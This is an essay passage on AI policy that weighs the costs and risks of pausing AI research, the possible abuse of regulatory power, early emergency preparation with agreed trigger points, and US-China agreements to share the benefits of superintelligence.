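Delay leads to preventable deaths. About 10 million people die of cancer each year. If faster research would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths, before counting other diseases or poverty.

A small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could still justify that loss. A disaster that killed 15 percent of the world's population, the lower limit in Bostrom's definition of devastation, would kill about 1.2 billion people. A delay that caused a million deaths would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.08 percentage points. For a delay that caused ten million deaths, the threshold would be about 0.8 points. But nobody can measure such a change, and a badly designed pause could increase the risk.

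A pause could hand the lead to whoever ignores it. Buterin argues that in a world without total control, those who cheat most skilfully get ahead, and he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any rules. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, so a pause that affected only civilian companies would miss the greatest danger. He acknowledges that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but does not think such restraint can last forever.

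Governments could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are meant to prevent this, but officials who could stop most of the world's computing would still have enormous power over everyone who depends on it.

### Preparing early

Preparation avoids many of these drawbacks, because air filters and stockpiles are useful even if research never speeds up. But governments lose interest in it. The US government handed out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

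Written plans are not enough. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19. South Korea did better at the start. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, it had changed its law to allow emergency approval of tests, and it approved its first COVID-19 test 15 days after finding its first case. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden unemployment, conflict between states and loss of control over AI, along with war games to practise them. South Korea's experience suggests that governments should also have the legal powers to carry out these plans.

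Gradual change can also keep people from noticing when an emergency has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as when AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Whether that point has been reached depends on how automation is measured. By August 2026, AI was writing more than half of the code at Anthropic, but it was not completing more than half of the research and development work with only high-level supervision. A useful trigger would specify the measurement, who checks it and what happens next.

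Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. If one country has a 20 percent chance of winning everything and the other has an 80 percent chance, both should prefer guaranteed shares of 20 and 80 percent, because the first part of a vast fortune is worth far more to a country than the last.

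Once the race is over, the winner no longer needs the agreement and could break it. Promises would be more believable if each side kept something the other could not take, such as nuclear forces that can survive an attack or control of part of the chip supply. The chance to make such a deal is already shrinking, because American companies lead in AI and may see less reason to share each month they stay ahead. Some of the work also can't wait for more capable AI, because leaders who take office now may still be in power when the decisions are made.
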